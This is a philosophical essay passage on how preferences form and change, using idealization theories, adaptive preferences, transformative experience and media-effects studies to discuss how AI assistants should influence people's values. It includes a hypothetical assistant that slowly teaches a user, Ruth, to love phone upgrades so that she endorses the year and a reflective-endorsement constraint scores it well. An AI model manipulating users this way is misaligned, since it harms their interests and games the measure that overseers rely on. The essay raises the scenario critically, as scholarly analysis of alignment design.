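If he goes to the monastery first, his weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so he ends up preferring company. If he goes to the city first, the weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so he ends up preferring solitude. In each case he has lived in both places and made no mistake about either.

More experience doesn't settle the matter. If Tom keeps alternating, his weight eventually swings between about one third after each city year and two thirds after each monastery year. Averaging the two original results, 0.375 and 0.625, doesn't help either, because it gives 0.5, where he started.

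In this model the latest place has the most influence, but first impressions could matter more. After a year in the silent monastery, Tom may find the city mere noise and love the monastery more, while after a year of parties in the city he may find the monastery empty. Order would still decide which life he endorses, but he would endorse the first one he tried instead of the last. Tom starts with the same tastes, knowledge and powers of reasoning in every version, and nothing about him makes one order the right one. He could say which order he would prefer, but he may have no opinion, or his opinion may depend on which place he read about first.

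Some people would reach the same conclusion whichever experience came first. Someone who can't bear silence will leave the monastery whether he goes there first or second. How often order matters is an empirical question, but when it does, defining Tom's good as what he would want after reflection doesn't yield a single answer.

### Who chooses the way of reflecting?

Tom's problem is an instance of a difficulty that Joe Carlsmith finds throughout these theories in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). They define what is valuable for a person by the result of some idealising procedure, and different procedures give different results. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it, but would call it an insight afterwards. What these theories count as valuable for her therefore depends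 heavily on whether her ideal self has read it.

One could pick the procedure without consulting the person, perhaps by giving her all the facts. But even with all the facts, she may not know how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Adding a calm mood or a vivid imagination may settle it, but someone then has to justify choosing calm over passion. Carlsmith next considers using the person's present views about how to reflect. She may be divided about those too, or she may favour a method that shuts out evidence early and makes her mistakes permanent. Using the views she would hold after reflection is circular, and it rules out very little, since even someone who had been thoroughly brainwashed could be grateful for it afterwards.

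In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why it should matter whether preferences are formed under better conditions. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch shows the correct time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if nothing independent makes a preference correct, it is unclear why an informed preference has more authority than an uninformed one. A defender can answer that most people want to make informed choices. This is a good answer, but it rests on people's present attitudes, which Carlsmith has shown to be an uncertain guide to the details.

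Carlsmith allows that many procedures may give the same answer on some points. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. This much agreement may be enough for Ruth's assistant, because almost every informed Ruth would reject a phone that doesn't work. Yudkowsky's proposal faces a greater difficulty because it depends on agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes. If Tom and Nora each have several possible ideal selves, whether they agree depends on which ones the system compares. Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he wanted the system to stop safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

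Carlsmith concludes that a person can consult her possible selves as advisers but has to decide which of them to trust. By deciding, she partly creates the values she was hoping to discover.

### Choices that change the chooser

An adviser with superhuman powers might at least know what each life is like, which people deciding for themselves often don't. L. A. Paul (2019) imagines an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted can praise the life, but they explain that nobody can know what it is like without becoming a vampire.

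Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way and changes what they care about. Tasting durian, a fruit, meets only the first condition, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of an experience that meets both. To calculate expected utility in the usual way, a childless person has to assign a value to life as a parent. Paul thinks she doesn't know what she would be valuing, and that her values will have changed by the time she finds out.

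Several philosophers think she can know more than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind's view that someone with a good imagination can work it out from babysitting. Nomy Arpaly blames failures of imagination on details that never occur to us, such as that a giraffe's coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. Statistics may help too, though Sarah Moss points out that a person has to know which group she belongs to. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't rely on either figure.

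These replies are convincing for much of parenthood and weaker for something like gaining sight for the first time. But they mostly concern how well people can predict an experience. Even if Nora could foresee parenthood perfectly, including how much she would come to love the child, she would still have to decide how much that love should count before she feels it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), offers a way to decide. He wrote the book after a long period of wondering whether to adopt a child, and he proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She judges how likely each outcome is with her present beliefs, and values it by a weighted average of what those selves think of it. If she is certain of the outcome of option $a$, its value is

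$$V(a) = w_{\text{past}}U_{\text{past}}(a) + w_{\text{now}}U_{\text{now}}(a) + w_{\text{later}}U_{\text{later}}(a),$$

where the weights add up to 1 and the later self is the one that option $a$ would produce. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to adopt, and her selves value the options as follows:

| Option | Past self | Present self | Later self |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopt | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Stay child-free | 4 | 8 | 6 |

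If she gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her later self 0.3, adopting is worth 4.5 and staying child-free is worth 7, so she doesn't adopt. If she moves 0.4 from her present self to her later self, adopting is worth 7.3 and staying child-free 6.2, so she adopts. With her past self's weight held at 0.1, she adopts only if her present self's weight is below about 0.32.

Pettigrew's method is useful because it makes the disagreement precise. Nora can see that she and a friend who urges her to adopt may disagree only about the weights. But to use the method, she needs a way to set the weights and a common scale for comparing her selves' utilities. Giving more weight to selves who resemble her present one seems natural, but it counts against any choice that would change her, and whether to change is what she is trying to decide.

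Giving the later self a large weight has a different danger. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people's choices by the way options are presented. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. An adviser who could make Nora a contented parent could then justify almost any pressure by pointing to her later contentment. Regret isn't always a reliable guide either. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. She will regret whichever she chooses, so her regret can't show that she chose wrongly.

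### Objections from Rousseau and Hegel

A follower of Rousseau would worry that the people whose wishes the system extrapolates already compare themselves with one another, and that knowing more and thinking faster would give their imaginations more to work with. If they want to rank above others, better information won't let them all succeed. Yudkowsky could reply that many people wish they were less envious, and that his method counts this wish. This reply has some force, but Rousseau thought social conditions shape *amour-propre*, the concern for how others regard us. People who had "grown up farther together" could be neighbours of equal standing or a landlord and his tenants. These two upbringings would probably produce different wishes, and the phrase doesn't specify which to extrapolate.

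A follower of Hegel would welcome the idea of growing up together but object that nobody has done it. Hegel's servant discovered his own abilities by making coats, and predicting that he would discover them isn't the same achievement. If Nora learns from a system what she would conclude after an education she hasn't had, the conclusion isn't yet hers, and the people who would have recognized her along the way haven't done so. Hegel held that whatever a person is to recognize has to become her own, which is closer to Yudkowsky's rule for helping a friend than to his plan for a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's best answer is that some decisions can't wait. If people must make an irreversible choice now, estimating what they would think after more education is better than ignoring the question.

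The Hegelian wouldn't be satisfied with Carlsmith's alternative either. If Tom picks the monastic self or the city self without a reason, his choice is only what Hegel called caprice. Carlsmith could answer that the two Toms disagree about what counts as a good reason. To settle that disagreement, Tom would need a standard that doesn't come from either life.

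## Judging how a preference was formed

Tom's monastic self and his city self disagree about how to live, but they might agree that nobody should settle the matter by secretly drugging him. Some philosophers and AI researchers build on this kind of agreement. They think we should assess how people came to have their wants, and that neither people's present wants nor their idealised ones can serve as the target for a government or a machine.

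### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks they are sour because he expected to go without them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping him away.

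Suppose the fox values the grapes at 6 and a thrush values them at 4. A ruler who wants to satisfy the strongest preference should give the grapes to the fox. After a month behind a fence, the fox values them at 0, and the same rule gives them to the thrush, so whoever built the fence has changed who gets the grapes.

An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person believes she can get. That isn't always bad. If Nora injures her wrist and can no longer play the piano, she may sensibly teach herself to love singing. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, but *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that he never explains how it differs from the case of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox adapted unconsciously, but that alone isn't objectionable, since people also get hungry and sleepy without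 deciding to. Perhaps the difference is whether the person has a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer, that supports the change. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't hate it. Her dislike of the dishes seems more her own than her higher-order preference for obedience.

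Colburn proposes that adaptation undermines a person's autonomy when the influence is covert, so that she can't be aware of what explains her preference. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while thinking "I call them sour because I can't reach them." But Nora can say exactly why she took up singing and still enjoy it as much as before.

Ruth could test her wish for a phone in a similar way. If the wish fades when she learns that her assistant picked the reviews to keep her reading, she has good reason to distrust it. If it doesn't fade, she has learned less, because some wants persist even when people know how they arose, as with most smokers' desire to smoke.

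### People who have learned to want little

Amartya Sen thought adaptation could badly mislead anyone who measures welfare by asking people how they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty widows, although the widows were if anything more deprived. Officials who allocated medical care based on these answers would have favored the widowers.

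Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that governments should consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health, as well as how satisfied they are.

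People can easily use this conclusion to excuse disrespect. An official who discounts poor women's preferences as adaptive is in the same position as Abba Lerner's teacher, but also controls a budget. The philosopher Khader observes in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* that writers on development routinely blame the troubles of women in the global South on their lack of agency. One such explanation is that girls in sub-Saharan Africa struggle to finish school because they can't make decisions about their own lives. But a girl who is good at making decisions may still struggle to finish school because there is none within walking distance.

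Khader nevertheless thinks that adaptive preferences exist and that public institutions should respond to them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe they might change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, she doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious.

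Khader warns interveners against three mistakes. They may assume that a woman who chooses among bad options would want the same thing if she had better ones. They may also overlook a trade-off forced by her circumstances. In Khader's example, a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband may be protecting her income and physical safety. Finally, they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

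She replies to the charge of disrespect that interveners should start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with the women concerned what it requires. She also argues that oppressed people fail to want what is good for them only in some respects, so an intervener can build on the points where they already resist, such as the wife's hatred of doing the dishes.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Khader's account useful but objects that if the woman in the HIV example is choosing reasonably, the problem is her options, and it is unclear why her preference should be called adaptive. The reviewer also says Khader concludes that such women are autonomous because it would be disrespectful to call them non-autonomous, which doesn't follow. Khader admits that people who really don't want to flourish are a hard case for her.

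Khader's reply works well against the official who simply overrules people. It still leaves outsiders some power, because her definition depends on what "we believe" a woman might come to think. But this belief is only the start of a conversation, in which the woman can show that it was wrong. She couldn't correct a survey that way, or a theory that works out her ideal wishes without talking to her.

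### Working towards a value one can't yet see

People also change their own values on purpose. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. For example, Ruth falls asleep at the opera, but the way Nora talks about it makes her suspect that she is missing something. She buys tickets for a whole season because she thinks opera has a value she can't yet see. If she only wanted to please Nora, she could stop once she had learned to act as if she enjoyed it.

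Callard calls such reasons proleptic. The person acts on a partial sense of something good and knows that this sense is partial. When Ruth gets bored in the second act, she takes this as a sign that she should listen differently. By spring she may love opera for reasons she couldn't have given in autumn, and she will have done much of the work of forming that preference herself.

Callard's account partly answers L. A. Paul's problem of choosing a life whose value one can't assess in advance. Ruth doesn't have to commit all at once, because she learns a little more each evening about whether to go on. The account fits parenthood less well, since nobody can try it for an evening and then decide, though people can spend years growing into the role before and after a child arrives.

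Callard shows how a change of values can be rational, but we can't use her account to tell which changes are, because a recruit to a cult may feel much as Ruth does. Like her, he senses that he doesn't yet understand and treats his doubts as failings, and a cult leader can exploit this modesty.

### The value change problem

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Ammann starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. Ammann concludes that designers must make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, and calls this the value change problem.

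For the first premise, Ammann argues that people have limited minds and sometimes meet situations they have never considered, so they have to form an attitude to them. Reliable contraception, for instance, raised new questions about sex and marriage. A new value may replace an old one, add to it or refine it, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people. Ammann counts this as real change only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace.

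One critic replies that people's ultimate values don't change, and that anything that does change was only a means to them. Ammann's answer resembles the objection to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are constant: one can always invent a deeper constant, such as a love of pleasure, to explain a new love of poetry.

The second premise concerns how a change happens, whatever its result. Ammann imagines three people who all come to love jazz. The first suspects that jazz has something to offer because a friend is enthusiastic about it, and he listens attentively for weeks until he hears it. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third watches the jazz videos that a recommender system selects and is soon obsessed. All three end up loving the same music, so the music can't explain why the second case is troubling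 and the first isn't.

Ammann's test is self-determination, which covers how much the person directs the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. The attentive listener passes, the cult member fails, and the person watching videos falls somewhere in between. He could have stopped, but he began without any sense that jazz was worth pursuing, and the company that ran the recommender wanted his attention for its own reasons.

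Critics have found difficult cases for this test. People who join a new social group often pretend to share its values and end up holding them sincerely, because pretence is hard to keep up. Hardly anyone directs this process, and most of us don't object to it. In another case, an antidepressant can change what a patient cares about by acting directly on the brain, so physical interference can't be what makes a change illegitimate. The patient's consent seems to matter, but she may not know what the drug will do to her.

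Consent can fail even when the person knows what will happen. In another of these cases, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He might accept for the good he could do with the money. But each pill makes him a little more willing to take the next. Though he chooses freely every time and can always stop, he gradually loses his reason to stop. To handle this case, the test would have to consider how much motive a person still has to turn back, as well as whether she has the opportunity.

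Other changes may be welcome even though the person can't interrupt them. A critic compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. For example, a patient might ask a clinic to keep the doors locked during the worst week of withdrawal, and be glad of this both before and afterwards. Ammann acknowledges that the test will sometimes rule out a good change, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without letting people opt out, but accepts this because a rule that allows good results to excuse any method risks much worse. That seems right for a powerful system acting on people who haven't asked for help, but less so for the patient, who chose in advance to limit her own control. Ammann also says that self-determination isn't a complete account and that parenting and education would test it further. Small children can't direct their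 own upbringing, but nobody concludes from this that all their values are illegitimate.

The third premise leads Ammann to fear two opposite harms, and AI systems can cause both. A recommender may create an obsession, as in the jazz example. The opposite harm, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, comes from making values too explicit. Suppose a firm lists what it wants in new staff and has an AI system sort the applications. A human reader might see an unusual application and realise that the firm needs somebody quite different. The system applies the list more consistently, so the firm may never learn that its list was wrong.

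### Norms for a role

People already accept that whether influence is legitimate depends on who exercises it. A literature teacher may try to change what a pupil loves, but a shop assistant who tried to change a customer's religion would overstep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on this kind of practice by proposing that designers align AI systems with norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They also propose that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its norms.

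An assistant that follows such norms can treat Ruth properly without first working out what she truly wants. It can refuse to exploit her anxieties for the same reason a decent salesman would. People with very different values may also be able to agree on the norms, since each benefits from an assistant that doesn't secretly serve the others.

But the negotiators' own preferences have also been shaped by their histories. If widows who have learned to expect little take part, they may settle for little, and their agreement will have the same weakness as their answers to the health survey. Something like Khader's joint deliberation is needed before the bargaining begins. A general-purpose assistant also has no settled role. Ruth may use the same system as both a shop assistant and a confidant, and influence that is appropriate in one role may be an abuse of the other.

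Two AI companies have published rules for how their own models may influence people, though they did not negotiate these rules with everyone affected. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong, which is close to Colburn's concern about covert influence. Anthropic also asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on the model. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively.

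Each rule misses some cases. Ruth's shopping assistant could change what she wants by showing her more of whatever she clicks on, without pursuing any agenda. And asking whether a model would be comfortable disclosing its influence doesn't catch influence that the model hasn't noticed. Catching these cases requires someone to measure how people change, which written rules can't do by themselves.

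### Limits on moving a person's preferences

Such measurements are central to Kanwal and Tran's proposal. In their framework, an AI system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes her. They call these limits meta-preferences and propose five.

They describe people as having several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. Their constraint of inner coherence limits how much conflict may build up between these layers. Someone who works longer hours to support her family may end up neglecting them, and a system shouldn't make that worse. Bounded influence limits how far a person's preferences may move from where they would be under a comparison policy, such as minimal intervention. Epistemic integrity requires that the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not become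 less accurate on average, but it doesn't cover moral disagreements. Empowerment makes the system favour keeping a person's options open when it is unsure what they want, or when their preferences are unstable or in conflict.

The remaining constraint is reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of events from the start to a final time $T$, and let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at that time. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she then is with what happened. It is high if she can see a readily available alternative that she would have preferred. The system may act only in ways that keep this dissatisfaction within a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$:

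$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

The difficulty is that the system helps to produce $\theta_T$, much as Emile's tutor helped to produce Emile's gratitude to him. Suppose dissatisfaction is scored from 0 to 10 and the constraint allows a score of up to 2. One assistant helps Ruth pay off her loan, and in December she scores the year 1 because she would have liked another holiday. A second assistant gradually teaches her to love upgrading her phone. Her loan has grown by December, but she scores the year 0.5. With the preferences she had in January, she would have scored it 8. Both years satisfy the constraint, and the second gets the better score.

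But Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone, so their other constraints might still stop the second assistant.

Bounded influence, which limits how far the assistant can move a preference from where it would otherwise be, might help. Suppose the strength of Ruth's wish for the newest model, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.3 without the assistant. If the assistant raises it by 0.02 a month, the gap reaches 0.12 in the sixth month and breaks a limit of 0.1. The constraint also limits the running total of these gaps, so a lasting shift counts for less the later it begins. A shift of 0.1 that begins in January adds 0.1 every month, or 1.2 by December, while the same shift made in December adds only 0.1. Influence therefore adds least to the total just before the final evaluation, when it is also most useful for manufacturing endorsement. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring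 endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, and this example is a good reason to do so.

The other constraints help only partly. Epistemic integrity rules out fake reviews, but an assistant can still change what Ruth cares about by choosing which true reviews she sees. Inner coherence can even favour the wrong change, since the wife in Friedman's example would become more coherent if she stopped minding the dishes. Empowerment protects Ruth most when the assistant is unsure what she wants, so an assistant that makes her simple and predictable also weakens that protection.

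A limit on the size of a change also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. A season of opera could change Ruth's tastes more than a year of phone reviews. Kanwal and Tran respond by letting the comparison vary, so that designers might compare an AI tutor with a human one instead of with no tutor. This is sensible, but choosing the comparison then requires most of the moral judgment. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention fails where a person's existing path contains serious harm, such as discrimination or addiction. For the widows near Calcutta, that comparison would preserve their low expectations.

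They don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones, and they leave open the tolerances and how to measure preferences. Their framework still improves on asking people afterwards whether they are happy, because designers must state what they are comparing and how much change they will allow. Designers could strengthen it by telling Ruth, before asking for her verdict, how the assistant influenced her, and by letting her hear from people it hadn't influenced.

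### Where the standard comes from

Openness, self-determination and coherence are also values that people learn from their society. A nun brought up to prize obedience may think that directing one's own development is vanity. If Ammann replies that self-determination matters more, the nun can point out that upbringing shaped both their views. Any further standard Ammann appeals to will also have a social history.

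This regress isn't fatal, because a social origin by itself doesn't discredit a standard any more than it discredits a preference. One can also apply a standard to its own history. If a society came to value self-determination only because its rulers jailed everyone who disagreed, then the way people acquired the standard violates it. Some standards fail this check, but several will pass, including obedience if people learned it by obeying.

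John Rawls looked for a standpoint that depended less on what people already want. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he accepted that an economic system shapes its members' wants as well as satisfying them. If justice meant satisfying existing wants, institutions would help create the standard by which people judge them. Rawls therefore imagined people choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance about who they are. He argued that they would try to secure primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social basis of self-respect, because these are useful for almost any plan of life.

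This deals well with the fox, because somebody who might turn out to be a widow with low expectations wouldn't accept a rule that gave her less because she had stopped asking for more. But in 1973 the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz objected that primary goods aren't equally useful to everyone. Extra income does more for Tom if he lives in the city than if he enters the monastery, so the standpoint is less neutral than it looks. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls himself started from ideas in the public culture of democratic societies, above all the idea of citizens as free and equal.

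That brought him closer to the view that critics can work from within a society's own norms, which Michael Walzer defends in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, held Americans to the Declaration of Independence, which they celebrated every July. His audience already professed the standard he used, so he didn't need one from outside. The maid does the same on a small scale when she asks what a sumptuary law is for, and so whether she can endorse it.

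Criticism of this kind has an advantage over Rawls's earlier method because the people who need to change already accept its starting point. But societies profess conflicting norms. Both defenders and opponents of slavery, for example, quoted scripture. The critic needs a reason to prefer one norm to another, and it helps to ask, as Rawls did, which norm people would accept if they might be the ones who suffer under it.

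For AI systems, the two methods seem suited to different jobs. Existing norms for teachers, doctors and salespeople contain much detail about acceptable influence that nobody could derive from behind Rawls's veil. His method is more useful when people have no complaints because they have adapted to their circumstances. Criticism from within also depends on people having norms that the AI system hasn't shaped. If Ruth learned from her assistant what a good assistant is like, she will need to talk to someone else before she can judge the assistant.

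## How far society, media and AI systems change what people want

Whether Ruth needs other people's advice about her assistant depends partly on how much an assistant can change her. Rousseau and Hegel thought that society forms people's desires, but neither could measure this. Researchers have since measured some cases, usually by recording births, purchases or survey answers. But any of these can change because a person's basic wants changed, because she learned something, or because an option became easier to get.

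### Television, births and bodies

Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and about three in 1991. During much of that time, the television network Globo was spreading across the country with its evening soap operas. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 of the soap operas and found that 72 per cent of the leading women under fifty had no children and 21 per cent had only one. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so they could use census records to compare women who had it with similar women who didn't yet. The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, about 5 per cent of the average. The effect was larger for poorer women.

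Parents copied the characters' names too. In areas with the signal, there was about a 33 per cent chance that the twenty most popular baby names included one from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere. A rival network that relied more on imported programmes had no similar effect on births, which suggests that the stories mattered more than the hours people spent watching. But a census doesn't record how many children a woman wanted. Some viewers may have come to want small families, while others may already have wanted one and learned from television that respectable women had them.

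Anne Becker and colleagues (2002) came closer to measuring desire in Nadroga, a part of Fiji where people had traditionally admired robust bodies. They surveyed 63 schoolgirls in 1995, within weeks of television's arrival, and 65 in 1998. The share whose answers suggested disordered eating rose from 12.7 to 29.2 per cent. No girl in 1995 reported making herself vomit to control her weight, but 11.3 per cent did in 1998. That year, 74 per cent also said they felt too big or fat at least some of the time. In interviews, girls said they wanted to look like the women on television, and some thought being slim would help them get a job.

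If a girl wants to be slim only to get a job, her belief about employers has changed but her desire for work has not. A girl who feels ashamed of her body when she is alone has probably acquired a new ideal, and the survey answers about feeling fat suggest that many girls had. It is harder to say how much of this change television caused, because the researchers surveyed different girls in the two years and had no comparison group without television, and Fiji was also changing in other ways.

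### Living under a different state

Germany offers a better comparison, because the border that divided it after 1945 had little to do with what people on either side wanted. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used a large German survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for people who were unemployed, ill or old. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences. The gap was widest among older people, who in the East had lived under communism longest.

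The gap between East and West Germans' views was also closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear in 20 to 40 years. About a third of the convergence would come from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest from individuals changing their views. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose work Kanwal and Tran cite, argued that early conditions shape people's core values and that societies change as new generations replace old ones. The German estimate suggests that adults can also change a good deal over decades.

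Even here, beliefs account for some of the difference. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how people's lives turn out. Someone who believes this has a reason to favour state support even if she shares the values of a West German who thinks hard work usually leads to success. The study is strong evidence that institutions change what people want from government, but weaker evidence that they change people's underlying values.

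### Other people's choices

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided everyone else at random among eight copies of the site, each showing how many times its earlier visitors had downloaded each song. All eight copies started with no downloads, but different songs became hits in different copies. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one copy and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

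Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the Music Lab experiment and found that seeing how often others had downloaded a song mainly affected whether people tried it. Once they had heard it, its popularity made little difference to whether they downloaded it. Visitors were using the download counts to judge which songs might be worth hearing. Over a longer period this could still shape taste, because people can't grow to love a song they never hear, but the experiment was too short to test that.

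People sometimes care about how much they have relative to others for its own sake. In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. Respondents cared much less about relative position when asked about holidays.

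Suppose a person's utility depends on her own income $x$ and on how far it exceeds the average $\bar{x}$, with weight $k$ on the comparison:

$$U = x + k(x - \bar{x}).$$

In thousands of dollars, the first world is worth $50 + 25k$ to her and the second $100 - 100k$, so she chooses the first when $k$ is above 0.4. A survey like this fits Rousseau's *amour-propre* and Stigler and Becker's constant taste for distinction equally well, because it shows that people care about rank but not how they came to care about it. The choices were also hypothetical, so people who chose to be ahead didn't actually give up 50,000 dollars.

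### Prices from nowhere

All these studies assume that people already have preferences for society to influence. *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether people know what things are worth to them. In the study, 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about 56 dollars on average, and the fifth with the lowest about 16.

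The students' rankings were much more sensible than their prices. Almost all of them offered more for the better of two wines, and more for the keyboard than for a computer trackball. They seem to have known which things they preferred, but not how much the difference was worth in money. If an assistant asks Ruth what she would pay for a phone, her answer may therefore depend on the last number she saw, even if her ranking of the phones is settled.

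The size of this effect is uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments with ordinary goods and found only weak anchoring. An arbitrary first answer could still have lasting consequences if people then act on it. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. If Ruth buys a phone because an arbitrary number made it look cheap, she may come to prefer it.

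### What barely moves

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied the values people use to judge their lives, at first in 20 countries and later, with many colleagues, in about 80. He found that these values can be arranged in much the same circle nearly everywhere. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours, as with achievement and power. They tend to care less about values on the opposite side, so people who care unusually much about power tend to care less than average about the welfare of others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes the current version of the circle, which has nineteen values in four broad groups.

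This is evidence that values conflict in similar ways across societies, which limits how far culture can change which values conflict. A society could still influence how much weight people give each value. The same values can conflict in two countries while people in one put more weight on tradition and people in the other put more on independence.

Following the same people over time is a better test. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) measured the values of nearly 4,000 New Zealanders over three years and found that people who gave a value more weight than others did at the start usually still did at the end. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used American surveys in which the same people answered questions three times, two years apart. They checked whether people who had changed an answer by the second interview kept the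 new one at the third. On most questions, people tended to drift back towards their earlier position, which suggests that their views were settled and their answers varied somewhat at random. Lasting change was more common for public behaviour and for prominent issues on which national opinion was shifting.

People's views may seem settled only because nothing has disturbed them. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what some users saw. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the sites and saw different political content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,000 Facebook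 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They could rule out effects on attitudes larger than 0.12 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance between a person and the average.

These results are strong evidence about adults who had already lived through years of social media and months of campaigning, but weaker evidence about teenagers opening their first account. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed was probably not typical. Targeting a particular kind of content can have some effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts down the feeds of users on X for ten days, and these users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points out of 100. None of these experiments measured most of what people want,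 so a new feed might still persuade someone to buy a phone even if it didn't change their politics.

### The same question twice

When people change their answer to a question, alignment researchers need to know whether their views have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as the number of dependent children, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. They judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of these pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of facts and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed between three and five sessions over up to two weeks.

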